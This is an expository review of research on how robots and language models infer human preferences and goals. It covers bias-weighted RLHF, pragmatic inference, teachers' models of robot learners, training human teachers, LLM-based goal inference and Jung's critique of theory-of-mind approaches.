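*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gave each human judgement its own β. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between two answers from a language model and a program infers a reward function from their choices. People tend to get some kinds of questions wrong. In a famous example, Linda is a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who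 is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In their method, a second language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a bias of this kind, and the program sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(D₀ − D)))

where D₀ is a threshold and k controls how abruptly β falls around it. With D₀ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. D depends on the answer she chose as well as the question, so someone who gives the right answer about Linda still counts almost fully.

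Horter and colleagues tested this on data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. The resulting model preferred unbiased answers significantly more often than models trained without the method, and it did not get worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers built these preferences from collections of test questions, so they have not yet tried the method on the biases of real annotators. The method also relies on a language model to decide what counts as a mistake. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable, and language models can themselves overestimate how rational people are. Finally, a β near zero discards the biased choice, though a program with the right model of the bias might have learned something from it.

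### How an error reaches the pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot bases its model of the teacher on the literal model, so it inherits that model's errors. A high value of the exponent α in the teaching model strengthens whatever evidence the literal model finds, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the coffee drinker holds up her jar to show the robot what she likes. A literal robot gives the wrong objective, "avoiding caffeine", a probability of 73 per cent, as it did after the first morning. With an α of 5, a pragmatic robot gives it 99.3 per cent after this one demonstration, a level the literal robot took five mornings to reach.

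Some errors in a robot's model of a person affect a pragmatic robot less than a literal one. In the grass example, suppose that when grass is allowed, she still takes the pavement nine times in ten out of habit, but the robot thinks she would take it half the time. When a literal robot sees her on the pavement, it puts the probability of a ban at 67 per cent, when it should be 53. Suppose instead that she is teaching, with α at 1, and expects the robot to know about her habit. The pragmatic robot puts the probability at 80 per cent, when it should be 76. Her habit matters less here because, if grass were allowed, she would usually walk on it to show the robot that it was.

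A wrong β is harmless to a literal robot with unlimited data, but it can badly mislead a pragmatic one. In the small kitchen, a robot that assumed a β of 5 gave a probability of 97 per cent that the cook wanted soup when she waited. If her β is really 1, she will often wait by mistake when she wants salad, and the correct probability is 40 per cent. Most of the people who waited would want salad but get soup. The theorem about β doesn't cover this case, because Skalse and Abate assume a single agent and leave settings with several agents to future work.

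### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

All these repairs assume that the person has a reward function for the robot to find. Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two co-authors dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by values such as kindness, and that some values can't be weighed against each other on a single scale. They also say that a person can be rational without maximising any one quantity, and that utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

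In the shop, the buyer of the exercise bike prefers riding to watching television, but at home her preference reverses. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences change over time like this, there is no longer a single clear sense in which one course of action is better than another. A perfect model of her planning would explain how both preferences arise, but it would not settle which one the robot should serve. An agreed standard might settle this, for example by having the robot remind her about the bike only if she has asked it to.

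The objection is weaker when the goal is small and immediate. Even a robot that follows the best possible standard for kitchen assistants has to find out whether she wants tea or soup, and inverse planning is still a reasonable way to do that. The objection is stronger for a robot that runs a household for years, because the robot must constantly decide which of her habits are choices and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it can't work this out from her behaviour alone. Someone also has to specify what counts as acting sensibly, and the people who live with the robot have good reason to want a say.

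## What the person believes about the robot

Someone teaching a robot to lay the table has to decide what to show it next. If she thinks it already knows where the forks go, she will move on to the cups, and if she is wrong, the robot won't learn where they go. Good teaching depends on her model of the robot as well as the robot's model of her. When Fisac and colleagues computed their equilibrium, they assumed that the person can estimate what the robot believes.

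She can be wrong about the robot in at least three ways. She may not know what it has already learned, perhaps because someone else taught it yesterday. She may not realise that a jug is hiding one of the cups from the robot's camera. Or she may misjudge how it generalises, and expect a lesson about forks to cover spoons.

A person teaching a robot can't inspect what it has learned, so she watches a few attempts and fills in the rest from her own assumptions. Sena and Howard therefore include the teacher's beliefs in their model of robot learning. In their example, a robot is learning to remove unhealthy plants from a tray. If it succeeds wherever she happens to test it, she may never demonstrate the task in the corner where it fails. She has even less information if the robot learns only after the lesson. In one study that Dallas and colleagues review, people who gave all their demonstrations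 before the robot started learning repeated themselves more than people whose robot learned and asked for examples during the lesson.

### What the robot already knows

Robots often learn preferences by showing people two options, such as two ways of laying a table, and asking which is better. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), the person instead creates both options and marks the better one.

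To see why this can be faster, suppose a cup belongs at one of eight places in a row, and she prefers it nearer to the right place. The robot assigns equal probability to all eight. If it asks whether place 4 is better than place 5, either answer rules out four places. Halving the possibilities gives the robot one *bit* of information.

A lopsided question can gain more, but only by luck. If the robot asks whether place 1 is better than place 2, there is a one in eight chance that the answer is yes, which would settle the matter and gain three bits. Otherwise the answer rules out one place and gains 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54. In general, if the robot gives one answer a probability of m, its average gain is

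−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

which is never more than one bit, and reaches one only when m is 1/2. The robot therefore needs three questions to find the right place among eight, and ten to find it among 1,024.

The person already knows where the cup belongs. If it belongs at place 4, she can show that 4 is better than 5 and that 4 is better than 3. These two pairs are enough however long the row is. The robot in this method is literal, meaning it takes each pair at face value, and all the extra information comes from her choice of pairs.

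She loses this advantage if she doesn't know what the robot has already learned. Suppose her husband showed it yesterday that 4 is better than 5, which left places 1 to 4. She thinks all eight places are still possible, so she picks the pair that would rule out the most, which is 4 over 5 again. The robot gains no information from this, though she expects it to gain one bit.

Mirenzi and Admoni call this *teacher-model drift*. They measure it as

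drift = log₂(possibilities she thinks are open / possibilities really open)

which here is log₂(8/4), or one bit. Every lesson she misses adds the number of bits that it taught the robot. Her wasted lesson does bring the drift back to zero, because she now also believes that only places 1 to 4 are left, but it costs her a turn. (This exact bookkeeping assumes that lessons contain no errors and that she never credits the robot with something it hasn't learned.)

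The robot can save her that turn with an *understanding statement*, which, like a lesson, presents two arrangements and marks one as better. To choose the statement, the robot keeps an estimate of what she thinks it knows, based only on the pairs she has shown it and the statements it has made to her. It then looks for a pair that is consistent with its own belief and rules out as many as possible of the possibilities she thinks it is still considering. Here that pair is 4 over 5. Once she has seen it, she can show 4 over 3 and finish.

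A simpler robot could give every teacher the same summary of its average belief, but that summary may mostly repeat what the teacher already assumed. In a small example from Mirenzi and Admoni, the teacher is missing two bits of information. A statement tailored to her supplies both bits, while a summary supplies 0.68 bits.

Four simulated teachers took turns, two rounds at a time, with rewards that depended on 10 to 30 features. The table shows how long the robot took to reach an alignment of 0.8, where 1 means it is certain of the right reward function.

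| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who always know what it has learned | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers who see only their own lessons | 1.1 | 22 |
| The same teachers, with tailored statements | 0.95 | 19 |

Even the teachers who had lost track did better than the robot's own questions. Plain summaries helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they were no better than saying nothing and sometimes worse. These teachers always picked the pair that seemed to rule out the most, and the robot's estimate of their beliefs was exactly right.

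Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated co-teacher but never saw its lessons. In some blocks of rounds, the robot began each of the person's turns with a statement, which the person had to restate in their own words.

By the end of a block, the robot was closer to the right objective with tailored statements than with summaries (p = 0.018) or no statements (p = 0.006). But half of the lessons came from the co-teacher, which always knew what the robot had learned, so Mirenzi and Admoni also looked only at the rounds each person taught. They added up how much those rounds reduced the reward the robot could expect to lose through its mistakes. On this measure, people taught better with tailored statements than with no statements (p = 0.038), but not significantly better than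 with summaries (p = 0.48).

The effects were also small. If the differences between conditions followed a bell curve, the largest effect would mean that about 62 per cent of people got a better result with tailored statements than with none. For people's own teaching, about 53 per cent would have done better with tailored statements than with summaries, which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The experiment included blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse them, so it doesn't show whether real people can teach a robot faster than it can learn by asking questions.

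A teacher can lose track of what the robot knows even when nobody else is teaching it. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a robot a rule by sorting cards, for example that red cards go in one bin, blue cards in another, and green cards in either. People tend to keep sorting red and blue cards, because those resemble the rule, and forget to rule out the alternatives. If a red card is also a diamond, the robot can't tell whether the colour or the shape mattered. When a person's choices showed this bias, the robot told them what they seemed to be teaching and which other rule was still possible.

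The 30 people in the analysis chose more informative cards after these messages than after messages that only reported the robot's own uncertainty. They also rated the feedback as more useful. But their sessions took just as long, they were no more confident that they understood what the robot knew, and many could not tell the versions of the robot apart.

### What the robot sees

A teacher may know exactly what a learner needs and still describe it in terms the learner can't use. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) paired people online as teachers and learners. The learner had eight seconds per level to steer a character around a screen and collect objects whose shape and colour determined their value. For some players, pink circles were worth the most, and squares always lost points. Teachers could see every object's value. Half could also see the learner's screen, but the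 rest didn't know which shapes and colours the learner saw. After each level, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the level while the learner watched.

The table gives the learners' average final scores over 164 pairs.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw the learner's screen | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the learner's screen didn't improve scores on average. Those teachers wrote messages like "top left corner is the best", which gave learners little information about the next level. Teachers who shared the learner's view could write a general rule about pink objects or circles.

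The demonstrators had an easier job. Most of them played as well as they could, whichever screens they saw, and the learners worked out which colours and shapes their teachers were choosing. The teachers' own scores didn't count, so they could have picked up a single object to show what it was worth, but Sumers and colleagues found no clear sign of such strategies. Demonstration was robust here because the teachers could act almost like literal humans, without any theory about what the learner saw. It was also less precise than messages from a teacher with the same view, since only learners who got those messages gave enough weight to the combination of pink and circular.

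A robot could benefit in the same way by connecting a person's choices with what its own camera shows, provided the camera can detect the property that matters. If she chooses glasses without chips and the chips are too small for the camera to detect, her demonstrations will look arbitrary to the robot.

Trying to work out what a particular learner can see is not always worthwhile. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) simulated teachers that watched a learner search a small grid for a key and a door. The teachers inferred which door the learner wanted and how far it could see, then chose a demonstration to help it in a larger grid, with a penalty for longer demonstrations. After watching a whole attempt, these teachers chose better demonstrations than teachers that ignored the individual learner. After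 watching only ten moves, a teacher with an approximate model of how learners move did worse than one that showed every learner the demonstration best suited to the average learner. A person who has watched a new robot for half a minute may also know too little about it to tailor a demonstration well.

### How the robot generalises

A teacher may know what the robot has learned and what it can see, but still has to predict how it will interpret the next example. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, with computer teachers and 480 human learners. The teacher labelled one example of each category on a grid of items, and the learner had to label the rest. The learner's grid could be arranged differently, so items that were neighbours for the teacher might be far apart for the learner. From the learners' answers, they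 calculated that a teacher who mislabelled 40 per cent of items but had a grid much like the learner's would do about as well as one who made no mistakes but had a very different grid.

People have a similar problem with robots. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle like sudoku. The participants showed it three tokens at a time. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it that colours must differ. If someone wanted to teach that both colours and shapes must differ, but showed two circles and a square in three colours, the robot learned only that colours must differ.

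Everyone wrote down what they were trying to teach. One group found out whether the robot had learned what they intended, a second found out only whether it had learned anything, and a third got no such feedback. The groups taught an average of 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 concepts out of 13, respectively. The first group's lead over the second was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The first group rated their understanding of how the robot learned at about 2 out of 5, no higher than the other groups did. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback stopped people from pursuing methods that had worked by accident.

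### Training the teacher

Researchers can train the person before the lesson instead of having the robot correct her during it. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), guidance and training for 32 novices reduced the error in what a simple robot learned by up to 66.5 per cent. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports that training improved people's teaching by 79 per cent on average, and by 64 per cent for skills they hadn't practised. The training method comes from *machine teaching*, which starts from a known learning program and works out the best examples to give it.

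Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, applied this to ratings. Each person taught a robot arm to reach a target by rating eight of its movements. The correct rating depended only on how far the arm was from the target and how large the movement was, not on the movement's direction. Large movements make the arm's path less smooth and can cause damage, so in one exercise the largest movement deserved the lowest rating even though it landed on the target.

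Ten people practised with the correct rating displayed next to their own, and ten practised without it. In the first group, the error in people's ratings fell by 83 per cent on the task they had practised, and the error in the robot's path fell by 89 per cent. The second group did not improve significantly. The first group evidently carried over what they had learned about rating to a new task, reaching a line instead of a point, where their rating error fell by 64 per cent. The paper also reports a 70 per cent improvement in the robot's path on this task, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't establish that practice improved the path there.

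The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues gives much stronger evidence of a benefit to the robot. Half of the 20 novices practised with guidance from a headset. They practised only with a prism-shaped block. The table shows how often a robot arm succeeded after learning from demonstrations people gave later, without this guidance.

| Task | Trained teachers | Untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism | 75% | 15% |
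| Lifting a cube | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl, in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching round an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later (average) | 84.6% | 45.6% |

Training therefore added an average of 63 percentage points on the two blocks and 55 on the bowl. Two months later, with no further practice, the gain was still 24 points with the obstacle and 39 with the fruit. Since the robot learned each task from scratch, the people must have retained the skill.

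Ten other novices got live warnings about things such as speed and collisions while recording their demonstrations. Robots taught by this group succeeded 20 per cent of the time with the prism, 27 per cent with the cube and never with the bowl. The warnings covered different things from the training, though, so these results don't show that practice beforehand is better than help during the task. The trained group also had 90 guided practice demonstrations, and experts had chosen the path, grip and speed to suit this robot.

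### Better teachers or cleverer robots?

Pragmatic reading brought no detectable benefit with the real teachers in the coloured-tile game, while training made the robot arm several times as likely to lift a block. These results seem to strongly support Milli and Dragan's suggestion of working on the human side of the problem, but the two remedies have not been compared on the same task. The robot in the tile game was inferring what someone valued, while the arm was learning to copy a movement.

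Training also needs somebody who knows the right answer. An expert can specify a good grip for a block, but if the robot has to learn how a particular person likes her table laid, nobody can show her a correct rating to compare with her own. She would have to practise on tasks with known answers and then apply the skill to her own wishes. The 2025 ratings study found no clear benefit to the robot from this kind of transfer.

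The skill may not suit every robot, either, since these novices had learned to give consistent demonstrations and the observer of the coloured tiles needed varied ones. Someone who will teach robots at work could reasonably do ninety practice demonstrations, but that is too many for a visitor who only wants a robot to get them a cup of tea.

Without training, people don't teach quite the way the models predict. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people designed bead patterns to teach a learner shorter sequences. They took the learner's beliefs into account, but their patterns were simpler than the standard model of teaching predicted, and a penalty for complexity didn't fully explain the difference. A pragmatic robot built on that model could read unintended meaning into this simplicity.

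Understanding statements can require as elaborate a model of the person as pragmatic reading does, but mistakes in that model should do less harm. A statement has to be consistent with what the robot believes, so if the robot misjudges what she thinks it knows, she loses a few seconds hearing something she already knew, whereas a pragmatic robot that misjudges her may lay the table wrongly. Unclear statements can still mislead her. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, points out that confusing feedback can give a teacher false beliefs about what the robot knows or how it learns. Statements also take up her attention, and Dallas and colleagues describe a trade-off in which robots that show more of their learning tend to demand more effort from the teacher.

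A plain summary may be a sensible start for a robot with little to learn. It requires no model of the person, and in the table-laying study people taught about as well with it as with tailored statements, although the paper doesn't compare it with saying nothing. In the simulations, summaries stopped helping once there were 20 features to learn. A robot that has learned hundreds of things about a household can't recite them all before every lesson, so it will need to estimate which ones the person doesn't know about.

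## Language models as models of people, and the case against modelling minds

The robots described so far can work out whether a cook wants soup or salad only if a designer lists those dishes as possibilities and supplies a model of how a person would make each one. This is manageable in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. But a real cook might make any of thousands of dishes, and under the Boltzmann model the robot would have to solve a separate planning problem for each. If she makes something that isn't on the list, the robot will infer whichever listed dish best fits her actions.

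Language models may help with both jobs. They learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and much of that text describes people doing ordinary things. A robot can ask one what somebody with a kettle and two tins might be making, or what somebody making a salad would probably do next. The answers are rough, but nobody has to write them in advance.

### Predicting actions with a language model

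*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the second job. The task is based on the board game La Boca. A person and a robot arm face each other and build one structure from nine coloured pieces on a grid four cells wide, deep and high. Each partner has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's. They take turns placing or removing a piece, and they can talk.

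The robot keeps a probability for each picture the person might have, and updates it in three steps:

1. For each candidate picture, a language model predicts what someone with that picture would plausibly do, given the structure as it looks from her side.
2. The language model compares these predictions with what she has actually done and scores how well they fit.
3. The robot uses the scores as likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

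As an invented example, suppose four candidate pictures each have a probability of 0.25, and the right one scores 0.6 while the others score 0.2. The right picture's probability rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.5, and a second round of evidence with the same scores would raise it to 0.75. This is inverse planning with a language model's guesses in place of a planner. In the paper's formulas, however, the robot compares the whole history of moves at every update and also carries over its previous belief. Taken literally, this counts the early moves twice and would make the robot overconfident.

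The language model also chooses the robot's moves, and ordinary code checks that each one is physically possible. If a piece would hang in the air, the code rejects the move and returns the reason, and the language model tries again.

Five graduate students each played with three versions of the robot: the full system, the same system without its estimate of the person's picture, and a reinforcement learning version trained with a simulated partner. The students' average score on a trust questionnaire was 68.6 before they started.

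| Robot | Average steps | Students who finished | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model, without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The four people who didn't finish with the third robot gave up in frustration, so its average understates how long it would have taken. The comparison between the first two rows matters more because it isolates the effect of the inference about the person. A difference of 1.2 steps among five people is weak evidence that the inference helped. The robot had time for only two updates per game, though its average belief in the right picture rose each time.

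The third robot's training method could produce competent play. In simulation, two players trained together by reinforcement learning finished every game in five steps. When one of them was paired with the language-model planner instead, the new pair never finished within the 15-step limit. The players trained together had presumably developed habits that worked only with each other, like a private code for the red and blue buttons.

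Someone still had to list the candidate pictures. The system also interprets the person's moves literally, because it models what she would do if she had a given picture, not what she might do to reveal it. It treats only her speech as meant to inform the robot.

### Combining words and actions

A woman filling a kettle asks her robot, "Can you get two?" She doesn't say two of what. The robot can work out that she probably wants cups if it has seen her take out tea bags, or bowls if it has seen her open tins of soup.

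Tan Zhi-Xuan and others worked on requests of this kind in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). According to *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024), this approach clarifies an ambiguous instruction by reasoning about the speaker's intent and the plan she shares with the robot. It assumes she means her words to tell the robot something about that plan.

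Ying and colleagues reuse the planning algorithm for a different problem, robots mishearing people. Their program first transcribes the request and has a language model turn it into a task for the robot. If the task is sensible and the language model gives it a high enough probability, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the program uses inverse planning to infer the person's likely goals from what she has been doing, and combines those goals with the sound of the request.

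For example, the robot may be unsure whether she asked for a tomato or a potato. Suppose she would want the tomato only for a salad and the potato only for a stew. The sound slightly favours "potato", by 0.55 to 0.45, but her actions so far make a salad four times as likely as a stew. The probability of "tomato" is then (0.8 × 0.45) / (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55) = 0.77. In a demonstration, a real robot received the transcription "Can you pass the CD box?" The person had already put out a bowl and milk, and the robot brought the cereal.

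The team tested the program on 280 spoken instructions for household tasks, to which they added background noise, accents or mispronounced words. It chose the right task 74 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a system that used only the transcription and 44 per cent for one that used only the person's actions. Google's Gemini Pro, given both the audio and a description of the person's actions, was right 70 per cent of the time, and human listeners 80 per cent. About 70 per cent of the program's wrong guesses were still useful to the person, compared with less than 40 per cent for the other systems. In 36 videos of someone making breakfast, the program was right 83 per cent of the time, while people were always right.

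The program assumes that the speaker acts Boltzmann-rationally, as if she were cooking with nobody watching, but it treats her request as information for the robot. The program needs a complete list of goals in advance.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a program that infers a person's goal without a fixed list of possible goals. It starts with a vague statement such as "I want a quick Italian dinner". A language model suggests dishes that fit the statement, scores them, and adds or removes dishes as the person cooks. BALI also scores how useful each possible action would be for each dish and for the person's stated preferences. It then looks a few steps ahead and takes the first action of the best sequence.

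BALI can also ask her a question. It measures its uncertainty by the *entropy* of its beliefs,

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of dish g. It asks when H is greater than C × log n, where n is the number of dishes it is considering and C is the cost of interrupting her. C is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. If four dishes are equally likely, H equals log 4, so BALI asks as soon as C drops below 1. If one dish has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it waits until C is below 0.68.

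Ghose and colleagues ran 967 trials, in each of which a simulated cook made one of 30 recipes averaging about 23 steps. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each program added and how often its best guess at the dish was right.

| Program | Extra steps | Best guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing each step | 13.1 | 56.4% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% |
| Conversation only | 13.4 | 56.7% |
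| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| BALI, with questions | 4.1 | 75.2% |
| BALI, with questions and a larger language model | 3.1 | 78.9% |

Without questions, BALI was hardly better than the other programs at naming the dish, yet it made less than half as many mistakes. The right dish was nearly always among its top three, so it could choose steps that suited several of them. Asking questions, about two per meal, greatly improved its accuracy at naming the dish. The paper also reports that with questions, BALI's last wrong guess came on average only 6 or 7 per cent of the way through. That is inconsistent with its best guess being wrong more than a fifth of the time, unless the average leaves out trials in which BALI never settled.

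BALI did better when it knew the 30 recipes in advance, adding only 1.9 extra steps without asking any questions. The simulated cook never made a mistake or changed her mind. Only three real people tried the system, all from the researchers' own group, and they had to say aloud what they were doing. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to process each step.

The programs by Mangalindan's, Ying's and Ghose's teams all treat speech as intended for the robot but interpret actions literally, as part of the task. None has a step to check whether someone took out the salad bowl early so that the robot could see it.

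### How well do language models predict people?

Replacing a planner with a language model also replaces the designer's assumptions about people with whatever the model learned in training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested those learned assumptions with gambles. Offered either $5 for certain or an even chance of $11, many people take the $5, although the gamble pays $5.50 on average. Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict people's recorded choices in 9,831 such problems.

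| Who made the choice or prediction | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher average payout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would nearly always take the option with the higher average payout, which people do much less reliably. Reasoning barely improved GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with real choices and slightly increased its average squared error. GPT-4o's predictions matched people's choices better when the researchers asked it what monkeys would choose.

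A second test reversed the first and went from choices to preferences. Someone who picks one sweet over a pair of others seems to like it more than someone who had no alternative. People had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97, and theirs correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from a model that assumes the chooser is nearly rational. People apparently expect others to choose more rationally than people actually do, and language models have picked up the same expectation.

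This may matter less when a person is teaching. If she acts with a human observer in mind, a language model that interprets choices as people do should interpret hers well. It is less reliable when she is choosing without trying to teach, because her real choices are messier than either people or language models expect. Liu and colleagues did not study teaching, so this is a conjecture.

Their models date from 2024, but later studies have tested newer ones on related questions. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the best guess is about 33. If everyone else has worked that out, it is 22, and further rounds of level-k reasoning lead down to zero.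 Language models often lost by playing "too smart", because they overestimated how far people had reasoned. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

A robot could perhaps have a language model make a choice and use it as a stand-in for the person's. The evidence is mixed on how closely such choices resemble people's. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most models had attitudes to risk comparable to people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek followed expected value more rigidly than people did.

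Choosing well is also a different skill from predicting people. In one experiment in *CogJev* (2026), the best-performing open model, Nox, typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 21 per cent, less than the 25 per cent it would have got by guessing evenly among the four options. The best predictor, Minitaur, had been trained on records of human choices and reached only 26 per cent. Such training doesn't always help. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), similarly trained models performed near chance and behaved nothing like people. Models that reasoned at length succeeded about as often as people, but they were better at drawing conclusions than at gathering information, while people gathered information well and then lost accuracy in drawing conclusions from it.

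### Knowing when to help

A robot that has inferred a goal or a false belief still has to act on it usefully. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 590 scenes built in two household simulators. In one, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The robot should realise that she is looking for the apple in the wrong place, and fetch it.

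The researchers scored each plan by how many of the actions in a reference answer it contained. GPT-4o scored 2.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.5 per cent, while a smaller model that the team had trained for the task scored 15.4 per cent. People did far better than the general models but still scored only 26.3 per cent, which suggests that the measure is too strict. A robot that told Alice where the apple was would score zero in this scene, although she might be just as pleased. The models tended to judge by the setting, so in a kitchen they might predict washing up when the person was searching for something. When GPT-4o graded the reasoning for consistency, it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a higher mark than the human participants, so a model can give a coherent account of someone's mind and still produce a useless plan.

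In these scenes the robot watches a complete video before it answers. In *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows events as they happen and should step in only when a false belief or an unmet goal is hindering the person.

| System | Stepped in when needed | Stayed out when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
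| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

(The abstract gives 36.6 per cent for MindClaw's first figure.) The high scores in the middle column mean little, because a robot that never does anything gets 100 per cent there. One of the other models tested got its 100 per cent this way.

MindClaw, the team's own system, keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are. When the researchers removed the record of beliefs, it completed no tasks. This result supports modelling minds but doesn't show a general advantage, because the researchers had designed the rest of MindClaw to rely on that record and had chosen tasks in which people have false beliefs or unstated goals. The people in both benchmarks were also simulated characters following a script. Newer general models may do better than the ones tested.

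### Jung's case against theory of mind

Jung credits theory of mind with major advances, but he predicts that robots built on it will reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle, even with better models of minds. He draws on conversation analysis, which studies in detail how people take turns and respond to each other, and on related work that treats understanding as something people do together. He attributes three assumptions to the theory-of-mind approach.

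On the usual account, behaviour gets its meaning from the hidden mental state that causes it. If someone waves in a corridor, you see the movement, infer an intention to greet you, and wave back. Jung argues that the situation explains such behaviour better than an inner state does. People say "thank you" when somebody holds a door because the situation calls for it, whether or not they feel grateful.

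Pragmatic robots share this assumption, since θ is in the person's head before the game begins. That seems right for soup and salad. If she wanted soup and the robot made a salad, it failed her, however smoothly they took turns. But what her action conveys also depends on the robot. In the small kitchen, the same wait by the same cook could signal soup or nothing, depending on how the robot was going to respond. Jung's point therefore applies to the signals in an assistance game, but not to the goal.

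The second assumption is that people understand each other by making inferences as detached observers, rather than by taking part. Jung traces this assumption to the false-belief test, in which a child watches a story without taking part. It fits standard inverse reinforcement learning well, because the robot could learn just as much from a recording. It fits a pragmatic robot less well, because that robot has to consider how its own responses affect what the person does. Such a robot takes part, but it still infers a hidden state from what happens.

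Jung wants robots to learn policies for keeping an interaction going and repairing it when it breaks down. As an example of understanding through participation, he cites a 2016 study by Dorsa Sadigh and others, in which a self-driving car takes account of how other drivers will react to it. But that car treats the human driver as a planner with a reward function, which the researchers learned by inverse reinforcement learning. The study is therefore closer to a combination of the two approaches than to an alternative to modelling minds.

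The robot that trained by reinforcement learning for La Boca is a more direct test, since it had a policy for working with a partner but kept no estimate of the partner's goal. It did perfectly with the partner it had trained with, but four out of five people gave up when working with it. Jung could fairly reply that it had never practised with people or learned to repair a misunderstanding. He also gives the example of language models, which he says give sensible replies merely by predicting what comes next. Researchers dispute whether the models infer mental states in the process, and Liu and colleagues cite studies on both sides.

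The third assumption is that behaviour and its context already contain the meaning, so an observer with enough data can extract it. Jung says that behaviour has only a potential meaning until someone responds. If you look over your shoulder to see who the person in the corridor is waving at, she may lower her hand, and no greeting takes place.

This is the weakest of the three assumptions, and researchers who model minds have helped to undermine it. The red and blue buttons mean nothing until the partners share a code, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of behaviour is enough to identify what a person wants. Jung also recommends that a robot treat its own actions as probes and learn from how people react. Fisac and colleagues' robot already does a version of this, because the value it assigns to an action includes what it expects to learn afterwards.

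A pragmatic robot is much worse at repairing misunderstandings. When one person hands another the wrong thing, a frown or "no, the other one" usually corrects the mistake in seconds. The robot treats the frown as further evidence about the same list of goals, using the same model of the person, even if the list or the model caused the mistake. Leonardo, the robot that pointed at a hidden button and looked questioningly at its teacher, came closer to what Jung wants, but it could ask only because it kept track of what she could see.

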